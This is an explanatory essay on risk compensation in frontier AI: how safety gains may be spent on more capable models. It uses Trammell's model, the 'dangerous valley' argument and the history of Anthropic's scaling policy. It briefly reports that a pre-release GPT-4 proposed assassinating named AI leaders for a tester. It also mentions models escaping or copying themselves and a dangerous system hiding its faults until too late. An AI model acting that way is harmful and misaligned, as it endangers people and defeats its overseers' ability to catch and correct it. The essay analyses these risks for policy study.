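# Risk compensation when AI developers earn permission to scale by demonstrating safety

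## What it means to earn a larger risk allowance by showing safety

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models have published policies under which they train or release a stronger model only after putting certain protections in place. The protections aim to keep the chance of a catastrophe low, such as a terrorist group using a model's advice to make a biological weapon, or people losing control of the model. They also allow a company to train or release the next model, which brings new risks. Total risk may therefore fall only a little, stay the same or even rise. Researchers who study the same pattern in road traffic and other fields call it risk compensation.

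Suppose a developer, Northfield, has a model with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. Its engineers spend some months improving filters and tightening security, which lowers the chance to 5%. A reviewer confirms that the risk has halved and allows the company to train a larger model as long as the risk stays within 10%. The larger model is more dangerous, and even with the improved protections it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. Northfield did real safety work and kept to its limit throughout, but the public now has a more useful model and the same risk as before.

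### The terms

Capability, often written C, covers how powerful an AI system is and how widely people use it. A developer can raise it by training a new model that can plan a laboratory experiment the old one could not, or by opening the old model to a hundred million users instead of a hundred testers. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay built around a simple economic model of one AI lab, combines power and breadth of use in a single index. It also uses a safety level, S. When S is higher, the same capability carries less risk.

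Safeguards are the measures that raise S. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run other AI systems to catch harmful use, and guard the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. None of these is enough alone because, as the Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains, anyone who gets hold of the weights may be able to undo the refusal training. Developers sometimes add safeguards before they have proof of danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety tier. Anthropic's tests had found no definitive evidence of dangerous capability, but it could not rule out that further testing would find some.

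Demonstrated safety is what a developer can show a reviewer, which may be more or less than the safety it has. If a filter stops every attack the testers try, that is good evidence of safety, but an attack nobody tried may still get through. This gap matters more as outsiders come to rely on what developers show them. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring developers of the most capable models to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced them, and answer to a government agency. Reviewers and developers can also reach different conclusions from much the same evidence. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, saw a private version of Anthropic's risk report and extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was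 low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

A developer can demonstrate safety with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for a large public chatbot. The case's objective is to keep the chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. Northfield's 10% is a million times that limit. The evidence includes capability tests and reports from outside testers who attacked the system. The case holds only within a stated scope, so the developer must write a new one once the system has improved beyond a set margin.

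Their sketch rests on the claim that the system is too weak to do serious harm. For more dangerous systems, Buhl and colleagues expect developers to argue instead that their safeguards work, or that the system will not use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe. Risk compensation can begin with this change of argument, because a developer whose case rests on safeguards can use every improvement in them to argue for building a stronger system. A better filter doesn't help a developer whose whole case is that its model is too weak.

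A risk allowance is the amount of catastrophic risk that a developer may create over a stated period. Writers on risk management call this a risk tolerance. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want regulators to set it as probability times severity per unit of time. One of their simpler examples is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They note that the American aviation regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. AI has almost no comparable limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' published policies and gives almost all of them less than 10% for defining a risk tolerance. Meta scores highest, at 22%, and none of the policies states a tolerance as severity times probability. Most allowances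 today are therefore implicit, and outsiders have to infer them from the safeguards a company chooses.

Finally, a conditional scaling commitment is a promise to train or deploy more capable models only when stated safeguards are in place. In the Carnegie primer's example, if a model can advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, the developer may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained a general promise of this sort, and the company has since rewritten the policy. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for legislation to bar models that cross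 capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

Northfield's story can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Campos and colleagues describe a relation between the risk tolerance, the capability threshold and the required strength of the safeguards, in which fixing any two determines the third. They add that few measures exist against the gravest risks, so in practice developers mostly have to take their safeguards as given and vary capability. If the safeguards improve while the tolerance stays fixed, the permitted capability rises, and a developer that uses all of the increase brings its risk back up to the tolerance.

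So "earning a larger risk allowance" can mean two different things. Northfield's limit stayed at 10%, and its safety work let it add capability without exceeding that limit. A regulator might instead raise the limit itself, say to 12.5%, for a company with a good record, and total risk could then end up higher than it began without anyone breaking a rule.

### Risk compensation and the offset share

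Risk compensation is riskier behaviour in response to greater safety. The idea comes from road traffic research on whether drivers in safer cars take more chances. It is also called the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely cancelled out the gains from safer cars by driving more dangerously.

*Notes on risk compensation* gives a possible example from AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models more reliable. That may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. Any capability the method added directly would not be risk compensation, because it would not come from the labs' decisions about how much risk to take.

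Crowding out is also easily confused with risk compensation. Suppose outside researchers publish safety work worth 10 units of protection, and Northfield responds by cutting its own programme from 30 units to 24. Total protection rises by 4 units instead of 10, so the risk falls less than the outside researchers hoped, but Northfield's models are no more capable. Under risk compensation, total protection rises by the full 10 units and Northfield makes its models more capable. Both effects can happen at once, but *Notes on risk compensation* excludes crowding out by assuming a lab that does no safety work of its own and so has none to cut.

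To say how strong the compensation is, one needs a measure. The offset share is the part of the expected risk reduction that is lost because capability rises:

offset share = 1 − (actual risk reduction ÷ risk reduction expected at unchanged capability)

Suppose new safeguards would bring Northfield's risk from 10% down to 5% if it changed nothing else. The expected reduction is 5 percentage points. The company then trains a somewhat larger model and ends at 8%, an actual reduction of 2 points. Two divided by five is 0.4, and 1 minus 0.4 gives an offset share of 60%. Other outcomes from the same starting point look like this:

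| Risk before | Expected at unchanged capability | Risk after | Offset share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 0% | The whole safety gain survives |
| 10% | 5% | 8% | 60% | Risk falls, by less than half of what it could have |
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 100% | Risk is unchanged |
| 10% | 5% | 12.5% | 150% | Risk is higher than before the safety work |

An estimate of the expected reduction in risk has to start from the total protection the developer ends up with. If it starts from what outsiders contributed, it will count crowding out, where the developer does less safety work of its own because outsiders are contributing, as risk compensation.

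A harder problem is that the formula depends on the word "because", and nobody can observe causation directly. Suppose Northfield was going to train its larger model whatever happened, and that this model would have carried a risk of 16% without the new safeguards but carries 8% with them. Someone who compares only before and after sees a fall from 10% to 8% and calculates an offset share of 60%. But the true offset share is zero, because the safeguards did not cause the rise in capability. Calculating it correctly requires some idea of what the developer would otherwise have built, as well as the before-and-after figures.

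Timing complicates the measurement too. *Notes on risk compensation* describes a lag between a safety improvement and the capability increase that follows it, during which risk is clearly lower. A six-month study may find no offset where a three-year study finds a large one. The measure also leaves out benefits. When the offset is 100%, the world gets a more capable system at the old level of risk, which some people would consider a good trade and others would not.

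### Whose risk, and over what period

Arguments about compensation often mix up the risk from one model, the risk that one developer creates in a year, and the risk from all developers together. Suppose every model carries a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a developer releases four a year. If the chances are independent, the developer's risk for the year is about 3.9%. If better safeguards then halve the risk per model and the developer releases eight models instead of four, the year's risk is still about 3.9%. The offset share is therefore zero when measured per model but 100% when measured over the developer's year. Five such developers together produce a yearly risk of about 18%.

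Existing tools assess risk at different levels. A safety case, as Buhl and colleagues describe it, covers an individual system. Since February 2026 Anthropic (2026) has published risk reports that aim to quantify risk across all its deployed models, which is much closer to a developer's total. There is no settled measure of the industry's total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how to define risk so that it is comparable between developers and reflects the build-up across the field. It mentions marginal risk, the extra risk a model adds to what already exists, as one of several approaches now in use. A developer that counts only the risk it adds can find each increase small while the total keeps growing.

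Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reflects the same split, with a section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an explanation from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the recommendations as the steps Anthropic thinks the whole frontier industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risks reliably low. One developer's risk can also rise while the industry's total risk falls, as may happen if Northfield's larger model draws customers away from a careless rival.

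### Where the two sides part

One view is that when fear of a catastrophe keeps developers from building all they could, better safeguards reduce that fear, and the extra capability that follows uses up much or all of the safety gain. Amodei (2026), writing from inside the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build, so a developer with strong enough safeguards can make it very small and keep building. These views are closer than they sound, since Amodei also wants the industry to slow down enough to get safety right, and neither side disputes the arithmetic above. They disagree on four questions of fact and design.

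Whether a safety improvement leads a developer to take on more risk depends partly on whether safety concerns were restraining it. A company already building as fast as its money and computers allow has no capability held back to release. The overall effect also depends on rivals, who may copy a safer developer's safeguards or speed up. It matters, too, whether the demonstrated safety is real. If the reviewer believed that Northfield's risk had fallen to 5% when it had fallen only to 6%, and the same proportional error carried over to the larger model, that model would run at 12% while everyone believed it was at 10%. Much also depends on what the allowance rule limits. Northfield's rule capped risk at the old 10%. If the reviewer had lowered the cap to 5% once the safeguards were in place, or had capped capability itself, the larger model would have had to wait and the public would have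 kept the reduction in risk.

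## The case that safety gains are spent on more capability

The fullest statement of this case is Philip Trammell's essay *Notes on risk compensation*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2024. Trammell imagines a single AI developer with no rivals, which knows exactly how dangerous its systems are and does whatever best serves its own preferences. He shows that when outsiders make this developer's systems safer, the chance of a catastrophe can stay the same or even rise. He doesn't claim that this is happening in AI, and says he doesn't know how large the effect is there. He tries to work out what would determine its size.

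### What the developer chooses

Outsiders move first. University researchers, say, do safety work that sets the safety level S. The developer then looks at S and chooses its capability C, and does no safety work of its own. Once it deploys, the system either causes a catastrophe or turns out to be safe, and Trammell calls the second outcome survival. He gives survival the probability

P = exp(−C/S)

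where exp(−x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. It equals 1 when x is 0 and shrinks towards 0 as x grows, so more capability lowers the chance of survival and more safety raises it. Only the ratio between the two matters. With C = 1 and S = 2, survival is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, and with C = 2 and S = 4 it is 0.61 again. Zero capability in this model doesn't mean having no AI. It marks the most capable system that carries no risk of catastrophe.

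The developer's payoff is C + k if the system turns out to be safe and 0 if there is a catastrophe. The constant k is the value the developer puts on a world without the new system, compared with a catastrophe. It is presumably positive, meaning that the developer would rather have no new system than a catastrophe.

Trammell defines one unit of capability as whatever increase the developer values at one unit of payoff, so the payoff rises in a straight line with C by definition. His substantial assumption is that the payoff rises without limit, so there is always more capability worth having.

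The developer's expected payoff is the chance of survival multiplied by the payoff from surviving:

exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

Adding a little capability makes the good outcome better and also less likely. The developer stops at the point where the two effects balance, which is where the derivative with respect to C is zero:

exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S] = 0

The exponential is never zero, so the bracket has to be. That gives C + k = S, or

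C = S − k

When S is smaller than k, this would be a negative number, so the developer stays at zero and takes no risk at all. Otherwise, putting the developer's choice of C back into the survival formula gives

P = exp(−(S − k)/S) = exp(−(1 − k/S))

Here are the results for k = 1:

| Safety level S | Capability chosen, C | Survival, P | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
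| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 4.1 |

A tenfold improvement in safety has lowered the world's chance of survival from 100% to 41%. If S keeps rising, that chance keeps falling, but never below exp(−1), or about 37%.

### Why the value of doing without matters

The sign of k determines whether safety work helps or backfires. One more small step in capability raises the developer's payoff by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S. The developer keeps adding capability until these are equal. If outsiders double S, each step lowers survival by half as much as before, so the developer continues until the proportional gain from each step has also halved, which happens when C + k has doubled.

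If k = 0, doubling C + k means doubling C. Capability and safety both double, their ratio stays the same, and survival stays at 0.37. The offset share is exactly 100%.

If k = 1 and S goes from 2 to 4, then C + 1 has to go from 2 to 4, so C goes from 1 to 3. Survival falls because capability triples while safety only doubles. Had the developer stayed at C = 1, its risk would have dropped from 39% to 22%. Instead, the risk rises to 53%, an offset share of about 178%.

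If k is negative, C less than doubles when S doubles. A developer with k = −1 raises C from 3 to 5 when S goes from 2 to 4, and survival rises from 0.22 to 0.29. Survival would have reached 0.47 if C had stayed at 3, so the offset share is about 75%. This is the only one of the three cases in which safety work makes a catastrophe less likely, and it requires people who think a world without the new system is worse than the catastrophe.

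In the k = 1 case, most of the added risk comes at low values of S. Going from S = 1 to S = 2 adds 39 percentage points of risk, because a developer that had been staying out now enters. The offset share is undefined for this step, since there was no risk to reduce. Going from S = 10 to S = 20 adds only 2 points, and the offset share is about 109%. Once safety is high compared with k, the developer behaves almost as if k were zero.

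The risk levels in the table depend on the shape that Trammell chose for the survival curve, so the 59% chance of disaster is not a forecast of what careful developers will accept. The pattern depends less on that choice. Suppose the probability of survival were 1 − C²/S instead, so that small amounts of capability are almost harmless. A developer with k = 0 would then choose C = √(S/3), and the probability of survival would be two-thirds however much safety work anyone did. The risk is lower than before, but the offset share is still 100%.

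The last column of the table shows that the developer's own expected payoff rises at every step, so by its own values the safety work was a success. The problem arises when other people value the existing world more. Someone who set k at 10 but otherwise agreed with the developer would see the expected value of the future drop from 10 to about 6.7 as S went from 1 to 2, while the developer would see it rise from 1 to 1.2.

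### Safety work as a price cut

Trammell also explains the result with a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. The government wants people to eat more carrots, so it pays for better carrot farming. Land that used to grow one carrot now grows 1.2, and carrots get cheaper. The shopper will probably buy more carrots, but she could buy more potatoes, fewer, or the same number. If she only cares about calories, she will replace potatoes with the cheaper carrots. If she likes a certain ratio of the two in her stew, she will spend some of her savings on more potatoes. In an intermediate case, her satisfaction is the number of carrots multiplied by the number of potatoes, and she buys more carrots and exactly as many potatoes as before.

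The developer wants both capability and survival, and can only get more of one by giving up some of the other. When safety work doubles S, the developer can have twice the capability at the same chance of survival. With k = 0, its expected payoff is survival multiplied by capability, so it uses the whole improvement to gain capability and keeps survival where it was. With a positive k, it also values survival without new capability. That makes the two goods more interchangeable, so when S rises the developer gives up some survival for even more capability. A government that wanted more survival would therefore be subsidising the wrong thing if it funded work that raises S, because that work makes capability easier to get.

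Safety work generally can't reduce how much capability a developer must give up for a higher chance of survival across all capability levels. Survival is already certain at zero capability, so better safeguards can improve it only at higher levels, and on average the gain must grow as capability rises from zero. This holds for any survival curve that starts at 1 and that safety work raises everywhere else.

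Some safety work can still be an exception, and Trammell recommends looking for it. Suppose the developer with k = 1 and S = 2, who chooses C = 1 and has a survival chance of 0.61, gets a new safeguard that works only on systems up to that level. The safeguard raises survival at C = 1 to 0.78, which raises the developer's expected payoff there from 1.21 to 1.56. The payoffs from more capable systems don't change, so the developer stays at C = 1 and the offset share is zero. Trammell's ideal is safety work that makes the medium-capability system that was coming anyway much safer, without doing the same for the high-capability system that developers were holding back out of fear. He adds that there are many other reasons to work on the safety of the most capable systems.

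### Aircraft, and a limit on useful capability

Trammell points out that if planes still crashed as often per flight as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety improvements increased the number of crashes by making flying common. But later improvements made each flight far safer, and airlines didn't respond by flying recklessly enough to cancel the gain.

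Trammell's explanation is that a reckless flight offers little extra benefit. Passengers would get a slightly cheaper ticket and save the few minutes they spend on the safety video. Once planes are nearly as useful as they can be, making them safer gives airlines little reason to take more risk.

To put this into the model, suppose that no capability above 3 is worth anything to the developer. With k = 1, it follows the old rule until S = 4 and then stops:

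| Safety level S | Capability chosen, with a limit of 3 | Survival with the limit | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.38 |

Survival now follows a U-shaped curve as safety improves. It falls while better safety leads the developer to do more, and rises once the developer has nothing more to gain by doing so. Survival is 0.61 at S = 2 and doesn't return to that level until S = 6. It never becomes certain again, because the developer is now running a system that carries some risk.

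Trammell himself says that the turn at S = 4 is unrealistically sharp. He thinks that making planes 1% safer would make pilots slightly more careless, but by less than 1%. Near the limit, gaining the last bit of payoff takes a very large increase in ordinary capability, which adds a lot of risk. The developer therefore stops slightly short of the limit, and better safety always lets it move a bit closer.

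Trammell's example at the other extreme is heroin, which he compares with alcohol. Heroin is apparently more enjoyable, but far fewer people use it, presumably because fear of its dangers keeps use far below what it would be if the drug were harmless. If heroin became as safe as alcohol, he expects that more people would eventually use it than now drink, and that it would kill more people than alcohol does. An AI developer could be in the position of the airline or of the heroin user, depending on how far fear keeps it below its own limit.

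### Who moves last, and how quickly

The result depends heavily on the order of moves. If the developer has fixed its capability at C = 1 and outsiders then raise S from 2 to 4, survival rises from 0.61 to 0.78 and nothing is offset. Trammell thinks people often assume this order without noticing, and that there is some truth in it, since nobody changes plans the moment a safety paper comes out. But people respond to one another repeatedly, so a developer that could not change course this year may do so next year, and would then be choosing last.

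In the simple model, the developer adjusts at once. With a delay, the same improvement from S = 2 to S = 4 first raises survival to 0.78, and then survival falls to 0.47 as the developer builds up to C = 3. How bad this is depends on how long the fall takes and what else happens in the meantime. If new safety work arrives faster than the developer can build, survival could stay near the higher figure most of the time. Trammell counts a long lag as a reason to prefer one area of safety work over another.

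The model assumes that the payoff can rise without bound, that the developer chooses last, and that there is no lag. Under these assumptions, any positive k makes safety work backfire once that work is good enough to make the developer participate. Relaxing any of them can shrink the effect or reverse it. The model also leaves out rivals and assumes that the developer never misjudges how safe its system is, though misjudgement can make compensation stronger or weaker.

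Trammell thinks people are wrong to believe that rational users will offset at most part of a safety gain. He says one should typically expect them to more than offset it if they would rather do without the technology than suffer the catastrophe, and if fear is keeping its use far below what would otherwise be worthwhile. But he thinks compensation is probably only partial in most cases. Studies of safety improvements usually find at least some benefit, fear often isn't limiting use that much, and risk is lower in any event until users respond.

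In 2024, he thought the second condition mostly failed in AI, because safety worries were not holding developers back much. He expected that to change if developers became able to build systems with enormous potential benefits and large risks.

### The dangerous valley

In Trammell's model, the developer counts all the harm from a catastrophe as its own loss, but real companies don't. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) start from this difference in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, a paper for governments and foundations that fund alignment work. They define alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended, and argue that improving it can push a system into a "dangerous valley", where it is safe enough for the developer to profit from deploying it but not safe enough for deployment to be good for society.

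Some invented figures show how wide the valley can be. Suppose releasing a system would bring Northfield $10 billion and society as a whole, including Northfield, $20 billion. A catastrophe would cost Northfield $50 billion, which is everything it has, and would cost society $1,000 billion.

| Chance of catastrophe if released | Northfield's expected gain from release | Society's expected gain from release | What happens |
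|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$5 billion | −$280 billion | Northfield holds the system back |
| 10% | +$5 billion | −$80 billion | Northfield releases it, and society loses |
| 1% | +$9.5 billion | +$10 billion | Northfield releases it, and both gain |

Northfield releases the system whenever the risk is below 20%, but society benefits only if it is below 2%. The valley is the range between those two figures. Alignment work that cuts the risk from 30% to 10% makes society $80 billion worse off in expectation, because Northfield then releases the system. Further work that cuts the risk to 1% leaves society better off than it was at 30%. The valley is therefore a reason not to stop alignment work partway, but it is no reason to object to work that brings the risk below 2%.

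Like Trammell's model with a limit, the valley is safe on both sides and dangerous in the middle, but for a different reason. With k = 1, Trammell's developer takes on more risk even if everybody shares its values. In the valley, the developer and the public disagree about whether to release the system because the developer keeps half of the benefit and bears only a twentieth of the harm. If Northfield bore all of the harm, it would not release anything with a risk above 1%. Guest and colleagues therefore turn to measures that bring the decision closer to society's interests, such as licensing that lets a regulator block a deployment.

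They also say that the valley can open before release, since a sufficiently capable model may be dangerous while it is still in training. Anyone with influence over the decision can fall into it, including regulators and members of the public who put pressure on companies. A regulator can do so if it weighs the benefits of a new system more heavily than the public would.

Regulation can also restrain developers, and safety work can then loosen that restraint. Guest and colleagues mention that several governments were considering rules that would require AI decisions to be explainable in certain contexts. Research into how models work internally could help developers meet such rules and so deploy their systems more easily. As long as a rule holds a developer back and better safety work satisfies it, the gain in safety leads to wider use, even if the developer isn't worried about catastrophe.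 In a system of permissions, this restraint matters more than the developer's state of mind, because the reviewer's caution can take the place of the developer's.

Guest and colleagues still call alignment work extremely valuable. They expect funders can deal with the valley, and with three other ways the work might backfire, well enough to make their support highly beneficial.

### Has it happened already? The case of human feedback

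Trammell's suggested example from AI is the one mentioned earlier, that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may have emboldened some developers.

The history of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, lends the suggestion some support. According to Guest and colleagues, OpenAI first used RLHF to make the model as helpful as possible, then used a second round to make it less harmful. A tester who tried the model between the two rounds reported that it did its best to satisfy any request, however heinous. When he posed as an anti-AI radical who wanted to slow progress, it proposed assassinating leaders of the field and named them. Nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to release that version as the final product, so it is plausible that the second round helped make such a capable model fit for the public.

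That falls well short of showing risk compensation, which depends on what OpenAI would have done without RLHF. It might have released a weaker model, in which case some of the safety gain did go into capability. It might also have put a different filter on the same model, or released GPT-4 later. Trammell says only "may" and does not estimate the size of the effect.

RLHF also raises capability in ways that don't involve risk compensation. Guest and colleagues note that researchers have used it to make models better at summarising text as well as at refusing harmful requests. A more useful model earns more, which gives its developer more to spend on the next one. Someone deciding whether to fund RLHF research would want to count these effects too.

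Wei Dai (2025) makes a related argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Dai calls a problem legible if it is obvious or understandable to company leaders and policymakers, who are then unlikely to allow deployment until it is solved. Suppose a chatbot will help anyone who asks to make a poison, and also has a subtler fault that no one on the board understands. The company is holding the chatbot back because of the first problem. If researchers fix it, the company releases the chatbot sooner than it otherwise would have, with the second problem still in place.

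Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value from the standpoint of existential risk, because it leaves less time to solve the less legible ones. He would prefer that researchers make the obscure problems easier to see. In Trammell's terms, doing so would make developers more cautious without making it easier for them to increase capability.

Dai acknowledges a gap in this argument. He credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with the reply that some obvious problems have to be solved first. Researchers may need to learn how to align today's models, using methods such as RLHF, before they can align much stronger ones. Work on the obvious problems would then also help solve the obscure one, and whether it helps overall depends on whether it speeds up that solution more than it speeds up deployment. Dai answers that there may be problems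 even more obscure than aligning stronger models, and that these would be safer to work on.

One commenter distrusted arguments of this form, in which someone makes a clear improvement and other people then respond badly. The commenter said the standard reply is that "good things are good", and a more sophisticated one is to solve the actual problem rather than try to have less of the good thing, but did not necessarily endorse either. Another participant answered that the case against advancing AI capabilities also depends on other people responding badly, for instance by deploying a system too soon. That answer has some force, but safety work, unlike capability work, lowers the risk if nobody responds to it.

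### When only the careful adopt the safeguards

The forum post *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. P(doom) is informal shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity. The post argues that without regulation, developers can ignore safety research, so only cautious ones will adopt the new safeguards and slow down. Developers that are ahead also tend to pull further ahead, because better models attract investment and help build their successors. Over time, the lead therefore passes to reckless developers, who are more likely to cause a catastrophe.

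The author compares three futures. In what they call the status quo, safety research is strong and policy work is weak, and the leading developer ends up more reckless than in the other two. If both are weak, cautious developers carry only a small extra burden and still have a chance of leading. If both are strong, the law imposes the same checks on every developer, and reckless developers lose their advantage. The author therefore wants much more money and talent for lobbying and policy, preferably without cutting research.

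This is not risk compensation as Trammell defines it, because the cautious developer in the story becomes safer and less capable, and it is the other developers' actions that raise total risk. The two arguments also make nearly opposite assumptions about safety work. Trammell assumes that it makes capability easier to gain. In the post, it makes capability harder to gain, since testing uses computing power and a failed test can mean retraining the model. Both may be right about different kinds of work. A better method of stopping misuse can let a developer release sooner, while research showing that a model needs another six weeks of tests will delay its release. But the same safeguard can't both speed up and delay the same developer at the same time, so anyone who uses both arguments against safety research in general needs to say which kind of work each applies to.

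The post's author thinks the claim that caution slows developers down is perhaps the weakest premise. The author supports the claim with Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, after which the government designated the company a supply chain risk and federal contractors could not use its products. The dispute shows that a developer can lose business by being cautious, but not that the loss is large enough to change who leads. The author also says that the top developers' capabilities were similar despite their differences over safety.

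The author lists several other ways the argument could fail. Even the worst developers may pick up some of the safety research, which could leave them safer than the typical developer would have been without it. Business customers may prefer a supplier that won't leak their data. Accidents may set reckless developers back more than testing slows careful ones, though the author fears that a dangerous enough system would hide its faults until it was too late. Safety research may also make the tests cheaper to run, in which case adopting them would slow a careful developer very little.

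## The case that safeguards rightly unlock further scaling

The companies that wrote the first scaling policies also expected and wanted better safeguards to lead to more capable models. When Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it wrote that the policy gave the company a direct incentive to solve safety problems "as a way to unlock further scaling". It compared the policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before they sell a product. A manufacturer that shows its new aircraft is safe gets to sell it, and few people think that selling it cancels the benefit of the safety work.

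### What the companies promised

Version 1.0 of the policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled loosely on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. The best models of 2023 were at ASL-2. They could sometimes give information about biological weapons, but too unreliably to be useful. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to act and copy itself without human help.

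Each level required two sets of protections. Before training a model of that level, Anthropic needed containment measures, such as strong security for the weights, because someone might steal the model or it might escape. Before anyone used the model, Anthropic needed deployment measures, such as misuse filters. It committed to pause scaling, "delay the deployment of new models", or both if it became able to build stronger models faster than it could protect them. It said the goal was not to prohibit powerful models but to "safely enable their use with appropriate precautions".

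OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have a similar if-then form. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares their clauses. OpenAI promised not to deploy a model with "High" capability "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". For "Critical" capability, it also required safeguards during development, whether or not it planned a release. Google DeepMind built its framework around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures".

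By December 2025, twelve companies had published such policies. METR found that all twelve described safeguards for deployment and nine set conditions for halting a deployment, but only eight set conditions for halting development. Meta's policy, among the firmer ones, promised to stop development if a model reached Meta's critical risk threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk.

All these clauses let a company that keeps improving its safeguards keep scaling. The first version of Anthropic's policy also let requirements fall when the world became safer, so a model that started at ASL-3 could drop to ASL-2 if, say, defences against biological attack improved. But Anthropic would not treat rivals' models as a reason to relax its requirements, because a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk from its own acceptable.

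### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer made this commitment unconditionally.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but stronger models were available before the trial ended. Second, governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to implement the protections for the highest levels. A report from the research organisation RAND,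 which Anthropic cited, calls its strictest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by writing easy requirements for the higher levels, but said that this would undermine the intended spirit of the policy.

Alongside its recommendations for the whole industry, the new version commits Anthropic to delay only in certain situations, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out in an appendix on competitors:

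| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction in risk |
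| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in pace for reasons that probably include automated research. A model whose only dangerous ability is helping someone make a chemical weapon would not qualify. Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3 against that danger, but the commitments to delay do not apply.

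Anthropic has also made no commitment to delay if it is level with one careless rival, because it then isn't in the lead and its competitors don't all have strong safety measures. This may well be the most likely situation. The company does write that it would strongly consider pausing in cases its commitments don't cover, and since version 3.1 it has stated more clearly that it is free to do so.

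Anthropic has nearly reversed its 2023 position on rivals. It now reasons that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers, and that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It added that this had not yet happened. To keep this reasoning from justifying every decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to explicitly approve any such decision that depends heavily on the argument that rivals already impose the risk.

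Critics had doubted the promise before the rewrite. One reviewer, commenting on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* on the forum LessWrong, credited the policy with making if-then commitments more prominent, but called its presentation misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause. The policy let the board change the rules after consulting the trust, and Anthropic later changed them this way.

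Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the rewrite in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic in October 2026. He also objected that the company had written a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. In the exchange that followed, part of which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. He also listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, including biological filters so strict that competitors advertise their own looser ones to Anthropic's customers. Those voluntary sacrifices are evidence that the company cares about some risks, but outsiders can't tell from them what it will do next time, which the old commitment was meant to make clear.

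### A pause needs a condition for ending it

A developer that stops scaling without saying what would let it resume gives its engineers no target and its rivals nothing definite to copy. Anthropic's 2023 policy avoided this by tying the pause to a list of protections. The company called the pause temporary and could end it by completing the safety work.

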